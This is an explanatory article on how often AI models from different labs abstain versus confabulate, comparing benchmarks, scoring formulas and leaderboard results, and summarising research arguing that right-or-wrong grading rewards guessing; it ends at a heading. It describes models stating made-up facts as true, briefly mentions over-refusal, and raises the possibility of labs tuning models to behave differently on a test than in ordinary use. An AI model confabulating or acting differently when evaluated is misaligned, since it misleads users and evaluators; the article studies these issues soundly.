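# Why AI models from different labs differ in how often they say "I don't know"

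## What counts as abstaining, and how is it measured?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn many facts in training and can reproduce them without looking anything up. When a model doesn't know an answer, it can decline to give one, which researchers call abstention, or make one up. How often models do each varies widely between developers, and between successive models from the same developer. These rates are hard to compare because they depend heavily on how responses are counted.

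Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) includes a question about who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*, an American detective series of the 1970s. A model might correctly name Tommy Morgan, make a reasonable but wrong guess such as Toots Thielemans, a far more famous harmonica player, or say that it doesn't know. A made-up answer stated as fact is a confabulation, though most of the literature calls it a hallucination, and the names of the measures still use that word. "I don't know" and "I'm not sure enough to give a name" are both abstentions.

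Abstention differs from policy refusal, where a model declines because it judges the request harmful or disallowed, regardless of what it knows. A model that won't explain how to make a nerve agent may still know the chemistry. Refusing a harmless request on these grounds is called over-refusal. Abstention also differs from hedging, where a model gives an answer but expresses doubt about it. "I think it was Tommy Morgan, but I'm not certain" still gives the user a name to check. The literature doesn't always distinguish these terms. For instance, the "hedging rate" in the FACTS results measures abstention.

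A model can also over-abstain, which means declining a question it would have answered correctly. This is hard to observe because the model never gives its answer. Most tests use closed-book questions, which the model must answer without search or documents.

### Where the behaviour could come from

During pretraining, the first stage of building an assistant, a model adjusts its internal numbers to get better at predicting what comes next in an enormous body of text. It gains nearly all its factual knowledge at this stage. This training does little to teach it to write "I don't know" when it lacks the answer, because in ordinary text a question about a harmonica player is usually followed by a name.

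Everything after that is post-training. It commonly starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example conversations that the developer wrote or selected. If some of those examples include admissions of ignorance, the model can learn at least how to word them.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of the model's own responses and pick the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and training then pushes the assistant towards responses that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer a confident answer to an honest "I don't know", the assistant will gradually shift towards confident answers.

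Verifiable-reward training is also reinforcement learning, but it scores answers with an automatic check against a known solution instead of human raters' preferences, which suits mathematics and programming. The developer decides how much reward to give for a right answer, a wrong answer and no answer.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model assigns 70% confidence to a set of answers, about 70% of them should be correct. Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a model abstains at a sensible rate. A model's internal confidence could be perfectly calibrated and the model could still answer every question, because nothing in its training connected low confidence to saying "I don't know".

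### The measures, and two models that trade places

Suppose a grader sorts the responses to *N* questions into *c* correct, *i* incorrect, *p* partly correct and *a* abstentions. Model X gets 60 of 100 questions right and 36 wrong, and abstains on 4. Model Y gets 55 right and 9 wrong, and abstains on 36. Neither gives a partly correct answer.

| Measure | Formula | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
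| Accuracy | c / N | 60% | 55% |
| Abstention rate | a / N | 4% | 36% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | c / (c + i + p) | 62.5% | 85.9% |
| Hallucination rate | i / (i + p + a) | 90% | 20% |
| Net score | 100 × (c − i) / N | 24 | 46 |

The definitions of hallucination rate and net score come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the net score as the Omniscience Index.

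X has higher accuracy, but Y does better on the hallucination rate, the net score and accuracy on attempted questions. Which model is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good a right answer does. If a right answer is worth 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −k, X scores 60 − 36k and Y scores 55 − 9k. They tie when k is 5/27, or about 0.19, so X is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about 0.19 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Ranking by accuracy is equivalent to setting k to 0, and ranking by net score is equivalent to setting it to 1.

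The same k determines when guessing is worthwhile. A model with probability q of being right scores q − k(1 − q) on average if it answers and zero if it abstains, so answering raises its expected score when q is greater than the confidence threshold, k / (1 + k). The threshold is one half under the net score and zero under plain accuracy, where any guess with some chance of being right raises the expected score. Jackson and colleagues suggest a milder version with a penalty of 0.5, which would put the threshold at one third.

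The hallucination rate is the proportion of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to get right. X's rate is 90%, although only 36 of the 96 answers it gave (37.5%) were false. Because models fail on different questions, their rates are computed on different sets of questions. Lucky guesses are left out of the rate because they count as correct.

A model can also have a low hallucination rate while answering few questions correctly. Jackson and colleagues give the example of Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model with 16% accuracy and a hallucination rate of only 26%. A model that abstained on every question would have a hallucination rate of zero. Its net score would also be zero, which they acknowledge would have ranked it fourth among the 36 models they tested. No actual model came close; the one that abstained most still attempted 42% of the questions.

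### How the main tests work

These benchmarks derive from SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024. It has 4,326 short questions, each with one answer that shouldn't change over time. The question writers kept only questions that OpenAI's models at the time got wrong at least sometimes. A language model compares each response with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. In 2025 Google researchers released SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 of the questions, after removing duplicates and unreliable reference answers. The SimpleQA paper also suggested penalizing wrong answers, and Jackson and colleagues based their index on that suggestion.

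Their own test, AA-Omniscience, launched in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. The questions are meant to be at the level of an expert in the field. An automated agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote them from authoritative publications, then revised or discarded the ambiguous ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

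Before each question, the model receives a system prompt, a standing instruction to give only the answer, without explanation, and to be clear if it doesn't know or needs more context or tools, since "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". A second model then assigns the response one of four grades. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain of the exact value without checking a reliable source or table" counts as not attempted.

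In October 2026 the company replaced this with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis, the new set drops the 600 questions that had been public and those that had become too easy, corrects some faulty ones and adds new ones. Most models score lower on it, which the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard attributes to the change of questions. Comparing an old score with a new one would therefore make almost any model seem to have got worse.

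Google's FACTS benchmark has four parts, which cover images, web search, answering from supplied documents, and closed-book questions. The closed-book part, FACTS Parametric, is the relevant one here. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) describe how they chose its 2,104 questions. They started with things that many users want to know and took the least popular topics among them. They required that Wikipedia contain the answer, because every model has probably trained on Wikipedia. They then tested the questions on five open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) and kept only the questions that all five got wrong. Three human annotators checked each remaining question. For grading, they adapted SimpleQA's scheme, adding an "unknown" grade for cases where the grader can't tell whether a response matches the reference. Gemini 2.5 Pro grades each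 response three times, and the score is the average.

The main FACTS result is accuracy, so a model gains nothing there by abstaining. The secondary results include how often each model abstained and how accurate it was on the questions it attempted. Cheng and colleagues point to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5. The accuracy of o3 is slightly higher, at 57.0% against 55.7%. But GPT-5 abstained on 13.3% of the questions and o3 on 1.9%, and on the questions they attempted, GPT-5 was right 64.3% of the time and o3 58.2%. GPT-5 mini abstained on two thirds of the questions and has the second-lowest accuracy of the 15 models, yet it ranks in the middle for accuracy on attempted questions, just above the larger GPT-5.1.

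All of these tests ask questions that have answers, so abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer but never better than giving a right one. AbstentionBench, which researchers at Meta released in 2025, draws on 20 datasets containing questions that nobody can answer as they stand, because the answer is unknown, the premise is false or the question leaves out something essential. For example, "How old was the president when the war began?" doesn't identify the president or the war. The main score is the share of such questions on which a model abstains, and the researchers found that training models to reason made them abstain less. A model could do well on AbstentionBench by reading questions carefully and still make up facts about obscure people, so an AbstentionBench score and a hallucination rate measure different things.

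### What distorts a comparison

The wording of prompts is probably the most underrated problem in measuring abstention. The AA-Omniscience prompt explicitly tells models they can abstain, which chatbot users usually don't do, so the published rates are best read as how often models abstain when encouraged to. A model that follows instructions closely will abstain more on the test than in ordinary use, and a model that abstains without being prompted gets no credit for doing so.

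The "not attempted" grade also counts policy refusals together with admissions of ignorance. Jackson and colleagues instruct their grader to use it when a model refuses, leaves the response empty, states that it doesn't know, or needs more context or tools. Because the set includes questions on health and software engineering, a cautious safety policy could lower a model's hallucination rate without making the model better at recognising what it doesn't know. Nobody has published how many refusals there are. Artificial Analysis reports that questions a developer's service blocks outright do not materially affect scores.

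Partly correct answers are a smaller problem. They count in the denominator of the hallucination rate but not as errors, so a model that rounds its figures when unsure can look more honest than one that gives a more precise figure. The AA-Omniscience grading prompt is also inconsistent about which answers are only partly correct, so graders have to use their own judgment. One rule counts "100.2 million" as correct when the reference is "100 million", but a worked example marks "28.1 million" as only partly correct when the reference is 28.

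Changing the grader can also change scores. AA-Omniscience first used a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as its grader, which had agreed with human graders better than the alternatives, and version 1.1 uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the graders for its general index of model ability that August, scores on the affected tests rose slightly even though the models hadn't changed. The choice of question writer can matter too. Jackson and colleagues concede that questions written by GPT-5 might favor related models. FACTS raises a similar concern because Gemini 2.5 Pro both drafted the reference answers and grades the responses, but Cheng and colleagues found that a panel of judges from three companies produced the same rankings.

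Many models now have an adjustable reasoning effort, which sets how much text they work through before answering. The AA-Omniscience leaderboard lists the same model separately at different settings. Comparing one lab's model at maximum effort with another's at its default doesn't separate the effects of effort from those of training.

Some services use classifiers, small programs that scan incoming requests for signs of danger, to divert certain questions to a different and usually weaker model. According to OpenAI documentation quoted by a commenter on Hacker News, requests that resemble cybersecurity work may go to GPT-5.2 as a fallback. Several Claude entries on the AA-Omniscience leaderboard are labeled "Default Fallback", which presumably means that Anthropic's standard substitute answered the questions the classifiers caught. The scores for those entries reflect a combination of models.

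### A defence from inside OpenAI

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, the same day Axios published *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). Within hours, a reader in Hacker News' *GPT-5.5* thread complained of a "huge hallucination rate" on AA-Omniscience, 86% against 36% for Anthropic's Opus. A user named tedsanders replied with what they called "a few biased defenses", which vary widely in quality. The user had written "(I work at OpenAI.)" in another comment in the thread, and the reply is consistent with that claim, since it refers to how "we train our models".

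The test runs without web search, while OpenAI trains its models to search, and this limits what anyone can conclude from it about ChatGPT with search on. FACTS suggests that abstention rates could change considerably. GPT-5 mini abstained on 67.6% of the closed-book questions and 22.5% of the search questions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose from 1.9% to 12.6%. The two parts use different questions, so these differences don't isolate the effect of search, but a closed-book ranking may not hold when models can search.

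The lack of search is a weak excuse for the 86%, though. The system prompt explicitly lets a model reply that it needs tools, and such a reply carries no penalty, so a model that had learned to rely on search could have given it every time. Search also doesn't eliminate the problem. In the search part of FACTS, where every model had the same search tool, about one in seven of GPT-5's attempted answers still failed.

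The commenter's better objection is that the test only separates attempts from non-attempts and gives no credit for "I think it's X, but to be honest I'm not sure". The test has four grades rather than two, but none is for a hedged answer. One example in the grading prompt is a response that disclaims knowledge of who first proposed a philosophical thought experiment, then offers two candidates, one of them right. The prompt grades it as not attempted. A softer hedge around a single wrong name would most likely count as an error, as it explicitly does under SimpleQA's grading instructions. A user may well find such a guess more useful than no answer and less dangerous than an unhedged one, but the scoring reflects neither advantage. The test also asks models for only the answer, which discourages hedging. The objection is valid, and it applies nearly as much to SimpleQA and FACTS.

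The rule about clarifying questions can also make a model appear to abstain more often. A model that asks what the user means is graded "not attempted", even if it would have made up an answer after hearing the reply, because the test ends after one response. It is unclear how much this matters in practice. The agent that wrote the questions was told to remove ambiguity, so there should be little to clarify, and only a model that habitually asks would benefit much.

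The commenter also points out that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model on the test. The hallucination rate excludes correct answers by design, so high accuracy doesn't lower it, but the point is a fair warning against reading that rate alone. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and 18 incorrectly, and abstains on 2, has a hallucination rate of 90%. That is as high as X's, but the model gives half as many wrong answers as X. The number of wrong answers users see depends on both accuracy and the hallucination rate, which the net score combines.

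Abstentions are useful even though people should verify anything important when a model's error rate is above 1%, because they show a user where to start checking. About one in seven of the answers Y gives is wrong, compared with more than one in three of X's. Someone who verifies everything still spends more time correcting X's errors, and most people don't verify everything.

The last defence is that OpenAI's models had been improving from GPT-5.2 to 5.4 to 5.5 on an internal test made from anonymised ChatGPT prompts that had previously produced hallucinations. This test is closer to real use than exam questions about coal coke, and the claim may well be true, but the comment gives no figures. Choosing prompts this way could also exaggerate the improvement over the model that produced the failures. If a prompt was included because an earlier model failed on it, and that failure was partly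 bad luck, a new model with exactly the same tendencies would fail on it less often. A gain between two models that were both released after the prompts were collected would be more convincing, but the comment doesn't give the collection date.

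## How much do models from different labs differ?

The gaps are large, but the order of the labs has not been stable. When Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26%, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of 88%. Jackson and colleagues reported that Anthropic's models had the three lowest rates, with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.1 Opus both at 48%. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta had released more than a year earlier, was close to those two at 51%. The rate was 64% for xAI's Grok 4 and 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5. Gemini 3 Pro came out within days and was more accurate than all of these models, but The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gives its hallucination rate as 88%, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

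Within a year, the top Gemini model was abstaining more often than the top Claude model, the reverse of what those results had suggested about the two labs.

### How the order changed

The table covers leading models from four labs. The launch figures come from the paper by Jackson and colleagues, except for Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy and net score and Grok 4's net score, which come from a DeepLearning.AI article, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Accuracy is the number of right answers per 100 questions. "Neither" means abstentions plus partly correct answers.

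| Board | Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score | Wrong per 100 | Neither per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025, v1 | Claude 4.1 Opus (Anthropic) | 36% | 48% | 5 | 31 | 33 |
| | Claude 4.5 Haiku (Anthropic) | 16% | 26% | −6 | 22 | 62 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 54% | 88% | 13 | 41 | 5 |
| | GPT-5, high effort (OpenAI) | 39% | 81% | −10 | 49 | 12 |
| | Grok 4 (xAI) | 39% | 64% | 1 | 39 | 22 |
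| April 2026, v1 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 36% | 26 | 20 | 35 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46–56% | 25–52% | 33 | 13–23 | 21–40 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | 20 | 37 | 6 |
| | Grok 4.20 | up to 32% | 17% | up to 20 | 12–17 | 56 or more |
| Later in 2026, v1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 73% | 43 | 24 | 9 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 50–65% | 13–60% | 44 | 6–21 | 14–43 |
| Autumn 2026, v1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 69% | 46 | 22 | 10 |
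| | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 11% | 54 | 5 | 37 |
| | Gemini 4 Argon | up to 48% | 4% | up to 46 | 2–4 | 50 or more |

Some of these numbers were calculated rather than published. Fable 5.1's hallucination rates of 73% and 69% are based on its number of wrong answers, found by subtracting net score from accuracy. For Opus 4.7 and Gemini 4 Carbon, accuracy was calculated from the net score *S* and the hallucination rate *h* (as a fraction) using the formula (S + 100h) / (1 + h). For Carbon that is (54 + 11) / 1.11, or about 59%. The 36% for Opus 4.7 comes from a Hacker News commenter who quoted it for "Opus" in the week GPT-5.5 came out, and the table assumes they meant the version then on the leaderboard.

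The ranges are bounds inferred from the models' rankings. For example, Grok 4.20 wasn't in the top three for net score in April, so its net score was at most 20. Given its hallucination rate of 17%, its accuracy was at most about 32%. All figures have a rounding error of about a point, so some rows don't add up to exactly 100.

By April 2026, the three models with the lowest hallucination rates on the leaderboard from Jackson and colleagues were Grok 4.20 at 17%, an earlier version of the same model at 22%, and MiMo-V2.5-Pro, from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, at 25%. None of the three was a Claude model. On Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, the first to use the version 1.1 questions, the lowest rates are from two Google models, Gemini 4 Argon at 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%, followed by Cohere's Command A+ at 14%.

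Anthropic's most accurate model, Fable 5.1, gives a wrong answer to roughly seven in ten of the questions it doesn't answer correctly. That rate would have placed it between Grok 4 and GPT-5 at launch. OpenAI's rate rose from 81% with GPT-5 to 86% with GPT-5.5, although GPT-5.5 gave 12 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions because it answered more questions correctly. The rate then fell to at most 60% with GPT-6 Astra.

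Even at a single date, models from the same lab can have very different hallucination rates. OpenAI had two recent models on the launch leaderboard, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Jackson and colleagues attribute the 81% hallucination rate to GPT-5, while The Decoder attributes it to GPT-5.1. The arithmetic supports Jackson and colleagues. GPT-5.1 had a positive net score, so it gave more right answers than wrong ones, and no model at launch got more than 39% right. Its hallucination rate must therefore have been below 39/61, or 64%. That is at least 17 points lower than the rate for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about three months earlier.

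### Could the test have changed instead of the models?

Fable 5.1 scored about the same on both versions, although Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* warns that their scores are not directly comparable. Its accuracy went from 67% to 68% and its net score from 43 to 46. Its hallucination rate went from 73% to 69%, a difference that could be due to rounding. One model is weak evidence, especially since most models scored lower on the new set, but this result doesn't suggest that the new questions greatly reduce hallucination rates.

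Google's improvement also began before the change of versions. Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88% on version 1, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had at most about 52% on the same 6,000 questions. Argon's 4% was measured after the change, so the exact size of the drop from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Argon is uncertain.

Changing the grader seems to matter less. Between launch and April, Artificial Analysis replaced its first grader with a newer Gemini model, and Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy went from 54% to 56%. If the new grader caused that increase, differences of two or three points are unreliable, but the effect is too small to cast doubt on a difference of forty points.

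Labs may also have tuned their models to this particular test, which is harder to rule out. In January 2026 Artificial Analysis added AA-Omniscience to its Intelligence Index, a general ranking that labs often cite when they release a model, and the hallucination rate alone now accounts for 5% of the index. Memorising the 600 public questions can't explain the change, because they made up only a tenth of version 1 and none of version 1.1. But a lab could train a model to abstain when a prompt invites it to, as this test's prompt does, and the model's behaviour in ordinary chats might change much less. Readers can't distinguish this from a general habit of abstaining using the leaderboard alone.

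### Why the hallucination rate misleads

Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude Fable 5.1 gave almost the same number of wrong answers on version 1, even though their hallucination rates were 26% and 73%. Out of every 100 questions, Haiku failed to answer 84 correctly and gave wrong answers to 26% of those, or about 22. Fable failed to answer only 33 correctly and gave wrong answers to 73% of those, or about 24.

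Fable gave 67 right answers and Haiku 16. More than half of the answers Haiku gave were wrong, compared with about a quarter of Fable's, so a user who trusted Haiku's answers because of its low hallucination rate would be making a serious mistake. Fable is a much better source of facts unless a wrong answer does roughly twenty times as much harm as a right one does good. Even then, the difference between Haiku's 22 wrong answers and Fable's 24 is too small to rely on.

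Haiku abstains far more readily than Fable when it lacks the answer. Haiku must be the launch model that attempted only 42% of the questions, since it gave a fully right or wrong answer to 38 in 100 and the next most cautious model attempted 65%. The other 4 or so attempts per 100 were partly correct. If Fable abstained as readily as Haiku on the questions it misses, it would give about 9 wrong answers per 100 instead of 24. Even this comparison is a little unfair to Fable, because the 33 questions it misses are presumably harder than the 84 that Haiku misses, and models may find it harder to recognise a wrong answer to a hard question.

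The hallucination rate is most informative when comparing models with the same accuracy. GPT-5 and Grok 4 each got 39% of questions right at launch, so each failed to answer 61 in 100 correctly. GPT-5 gave wrong answers to 49 of those 61, and Grok 4 to 39. This difference in behaviour can't be explained by one model knowing more overall. Jackson and colleagues draw a similar contrast between Haiku and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with similar accuracy but a much higher hallucination rate.

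When models differ in accuracy, the one with the higher rate can give fewer wrong answers. GPT-5.5's rate was 86% and Grok 4's was 64%, but per 100 questions GPT-5.5 gave slightly fewer wrong answers (37 against 39) and 18 more right ones.

On version 1.1, Gemini 4 Carbon gives about 9 fewer right answers per 100 than Fable 5.1 and 17 fewer wrong ones, both large differences. Under the earlier convention, where a wrong answer subtracts *k* times what a right answer adds, the two tie when *k* is about 0.54. Carbon is therefore the better source for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right one does good, a condition most uses seem to meet easily. Claude Opus 5.5 narrows Anthropic's gap somewhat, with a net score of 48 and at most 18 wrong answers per 100.

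### Two entries to distrust

In March 2026, Artificial Analysis showed Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude 4 Opus with hallucination rates of 0%. Claude 4.1 Opus had a rate of 48% four months earlier. A model that never answers wrongly has a net score equal to its accuracy, so with its launch accuracy of 36%, Claude 4.1 Opus would have scored 36 and ranked above Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led the board with 33. The 0% could be genuine only if the model had also lost some accuracy, and it is much more likely to be a missing value that the chart displayed as zero. By late April, the lowest rate on the leaderboard was 17%, and neither Opus model was in the top three.

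The 1% that Artificial Analysis later listed for MiniCPM5-1B may well be correct, but it is little evidence of good judgment. The model is tiny by current standards, with about a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned. A model of this size knows very few of the answers to expert-level questions, so it can reach 1% only by declining nearly all the rest. A small model that often returned an empty response would get the same score. Gemini 4 Argon's 4% deserves more weight because it comes from a large lab's flagship line, though Argon's accuracy can't be much above 48%, and it too gives no full answer at least half of the time.

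### What doesn't explain the gaps

Model size explains accuracy well. Among open-weight models, whose sizes are public, Jackson and colleagues found that larger ones answer more questions correctly. This makes sense because a model with more parameters can store more obscure facts. Grok 4 also fits the pattern. Elon Musk has said it has 3 trillion parameters, and it tied for the highest accuracy at launch.

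Hallucination rates don't follow size in the same way. Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than the larger Kimi K2 models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI because it guessed less. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B V2, with 9 billion parameters, beat models of its own size and some larger ones. Storing more facts lets a model answer more questions correctly, but it doesn't determine how often the model guesses on the rest.

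Anthropic, Google and OpenAI don't publish the sizes of their main models, so outsiders can't check whether the pattern with size holds among the models that differ most. Still, size alone is unlikely to explain the table above, where Google's rate falls from 88% to 4% while Anthropic's falls from 48% to 36% and then rises to about 70%.

General ability doesn't explain the differences either. MiniMax-M2 and gpt-oss-120b both did well on the Intelligence Index, which did not yet include AA-Omniscience, but had high hallucination rates. Llama 3.1 405B was well behind the frontier on most tests but had one of the lowest hallucination rates.

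More recent training data doesn't explain the differences between models either, since fewer than 2% of the launch questions depended on information that first became public in 2025. Random variation between runs is also negligible. When Jackson and colleagues ran a sample of models ten times each, the standard deviation of the net score was below 0.005, at most half a point on the 100-point scale.

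Subject matter affects the ranking more. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Those three models were within five points of each other overall, so a different mix of questions could easily have put any of them first. The mix is much less likely to explain the gap between Haiku's 26% and Gemini's 88%.

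With these explanations set aside, differences in training are the most likely cause. But a lab changes its pretraining data, model design and post-training from one generation to the next, and a leaderboard shows only the combined effect.

### Do other tests agree?

Google DeepMind's FACTS benchmark supports some of the 2025 results from AA-Omniscience. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined to answer 1.9% of the closed-book questions on FACTS, which fits its very high hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience. GPT-5's hallucination rate on FACTS is about 70% by Artificial Analysis' formula, if any answers the grader couldn't classify are counted as wrong. This is somewhat below its 81% on AA-Omniscience.

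The same calculation gives OpenAI's o3 about 96%. GPT-5 mini is at the other extreme, abstaining on two thirds of the questions, so the spread among OpenAI's own models on this test is about as wide as any gap between labs.

Claude ranks below GPT-5 on FACTS but above it on AA-Omniscience, at least by the benchmarks' main scores. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports closed-book accuracy of 76.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, 55.8% for GPT-5 and 30.6% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On AA-Omniscience, Claude 4.5 Opus had a net score of 10, just behind Gemini 3 Pro's 13 and about 20 points ahead of GPT-5's.

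Much of this reversal probably comes from the scoring, since only the net score favours abstaining over a wrong answer. Claude may also know fewer of the Wikipedia facts that FACTS asks about. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model lacks the answer or isn't sure enough to give it. GPT-5's lead over Claude shrank from 25 points to less than 5 on a different set of questions where the models could search the web, as either explanation would predict.

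A much smaller test gave a very different result. Monperrus (2026), a researcher at KTH in Stockholm, asked 29 models about his own life and checked their answers against what he knew. The GPT-5 family, several Claude Sonnet models and Gemini 2.5 Flash invented nothing about him, although Gemini 2.5 Flash had a hallucination rate of 88% on AA-Omniscience.

One biography is far too little evidence to rank labs. A model that made no errors may have declined to answer, or its training data may have included enough about the published academic for it to describe him correctly. The contrast may also reflect the kind of question. Training data contains many figures similar to the heating value of coal coke, so a model can easily produce a plausible one, whereas an unfamiliar personal name offers much less to base a guess on. If so, a model could reliably abstain on questions about unfamiliar people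 and still make up numbers in fields that its training data covers fairly well.

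## Why does right-or-wrong grading teach a model to guess?

If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other response, a guess might earn a point and "I don't know" never will. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this to explain why models still confabulate after post-training that ought to stop them. It argues that pretraining produces false statements about rarely mentioned facts, and that the usual grading then discourages developers from training the habit away. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, and the fourth is at Georgia Tech. *Nature* published a revised version of the paper in April 2026.

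### How pretraining produces false statements

Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with a simpler task, telling true statements from false ones. Take a large set of plausible statements, of which V are valid and F are false. A classifier sees one statement at a time, half the time from error-free training text and half the time picked at random from the false ones, and has to label it. Any language model can serve as this classifier: label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/F, and false otherwise. If the classifier mislabels a share m of the statements, then the share e of the model's own output that is false satisfies

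e ≥ 2m − V/F − δ

The factor of 2 comes from the test's even mix of false and valid statements. Each false statement is equally likely to appear, so each one the classifier wrongly accepts adds 1/(2F) to m. It also adds at least twice as much to e, because the classifier accepts only statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/F. Valid statements that the classifier wrongly rejects lead to the same factor for a different reason. The model gives statements below the cutoff about the right total probability, but the valid ones among them can have a combined probability of at most V/F, so the rest must fall on false ones.

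The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cutoff and their total probability in the training text. It's a weak measure of calibration. Pretraining keeps δ small, because otherwise the model could predict text better just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to separate right from wrong and m is close to zero. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has never seen a person's birthday can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues estimate how common such unseen facts are from the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. They use Alan Turing's idea that if many of the items in a sample appear only once, there are probably many more that don't appear at all. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a pretrained model should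 get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound subtracts terms that shrink as the data grows. For a perfectly calibrated model, the bound is about 8% with a million training examples and 19% with a billion.

Kalai and Vempala (2024) had proved an earlier version of the bound, without prompts or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. A model can avoid confabulating, despite what that title may suggest. The later paper gives the simple example of a program that looks up answers in a fixed database and says "I don't know" to everything else. The bound applies to models that closely imitate the distribution of their training text, and post-training can make a model imitate it less closely.

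Every lab pretrains its models to predict text, so this part of the theory predicts that all of their base models will make false statements. It does little to explain why the finished assistants differ.

### Why abstaining is never the best choice

Plain accuracy has a confidence threshold of zero, so any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Such a guess always exists because some answer must be correct. The probabilities of the possible answers therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is above zero.

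OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, uses the example of guessing a birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over 1,000 unknown birthdays, a model that guesses would score between two and three points on average and give about 997 false dates. A model that abstains would state nothing false but score zero, so it would rank last in an accuracy table.

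Search doesn't remove the incentive, because the model faces the same choice whenever a search fails to settle the question.

The proof concerns a test-taker who knows the marking scheme and wants the highest score. Models usually aren't given the scheme, so the incentive must act on their developers instead. When a lab tries a method for reducing confabulation, the model's accuracy often falls, and the lab may drop the method for that reason.

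### Putting the penalty in the question

The remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the prompt. A penalty of k points puts the confidence threshold for answering at k/(1 + k). Kalai and colleagues choose the threshold t first, then set k to t/(1 − t), which makes k/(1 + k) equal t. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 and 9 points for t = 0.9. The 2025 version misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds. The table gives the expected score for answering at four levels of confidence.

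| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* objects that penalizing wrong answers isn't a new idea. OpenAI concedes this, noting that some school exams have long done it. Kalai and colleagues say the new part of their proposal is telling the model the penalty, and doing so in the benchmarks that labs already compete on rather than in another hallucination test.

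"Why Language Models Hallucinate" makes a good case for stating the penalty for wrong answers in the prompt. If the penalty is hidden, a model tuned to answer when it is 50% sure will score badly on a test that expects 90%, and developers will never agree on which threshold is fair. If the prompt gives the threshold, one model can be the best at all of them. Testing the same model at several thresholds also shows whether it adjusts, which the paper calls behavioural calibration.

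### What the popular benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards to see how common right-or-wrong grading is. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know": GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval, Omni-MATH, BIG-Bench Hard, the hardest level of MATH, MuSR, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Together, these nine cover science, mathematics, reasoning, programming and following instructions.

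The exception, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real user chats on a ten-point scale, but it may still favour guessing. The grader is told to give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help solve the user's problem, which could easily describe an abstention, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations.

The audit covered only ten benchmarks, which the researchers chose for their influence as of mid-2025. One of the four leaderboards stopped updating that year. Since then, Artificial Analysis has given the hallucination rate a small weight in its general index. The audit is still convincing on its main point, that a lab chasing the best-known scores in 2025 had almost nothing to gain from abstention.

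### What the Nature version adds

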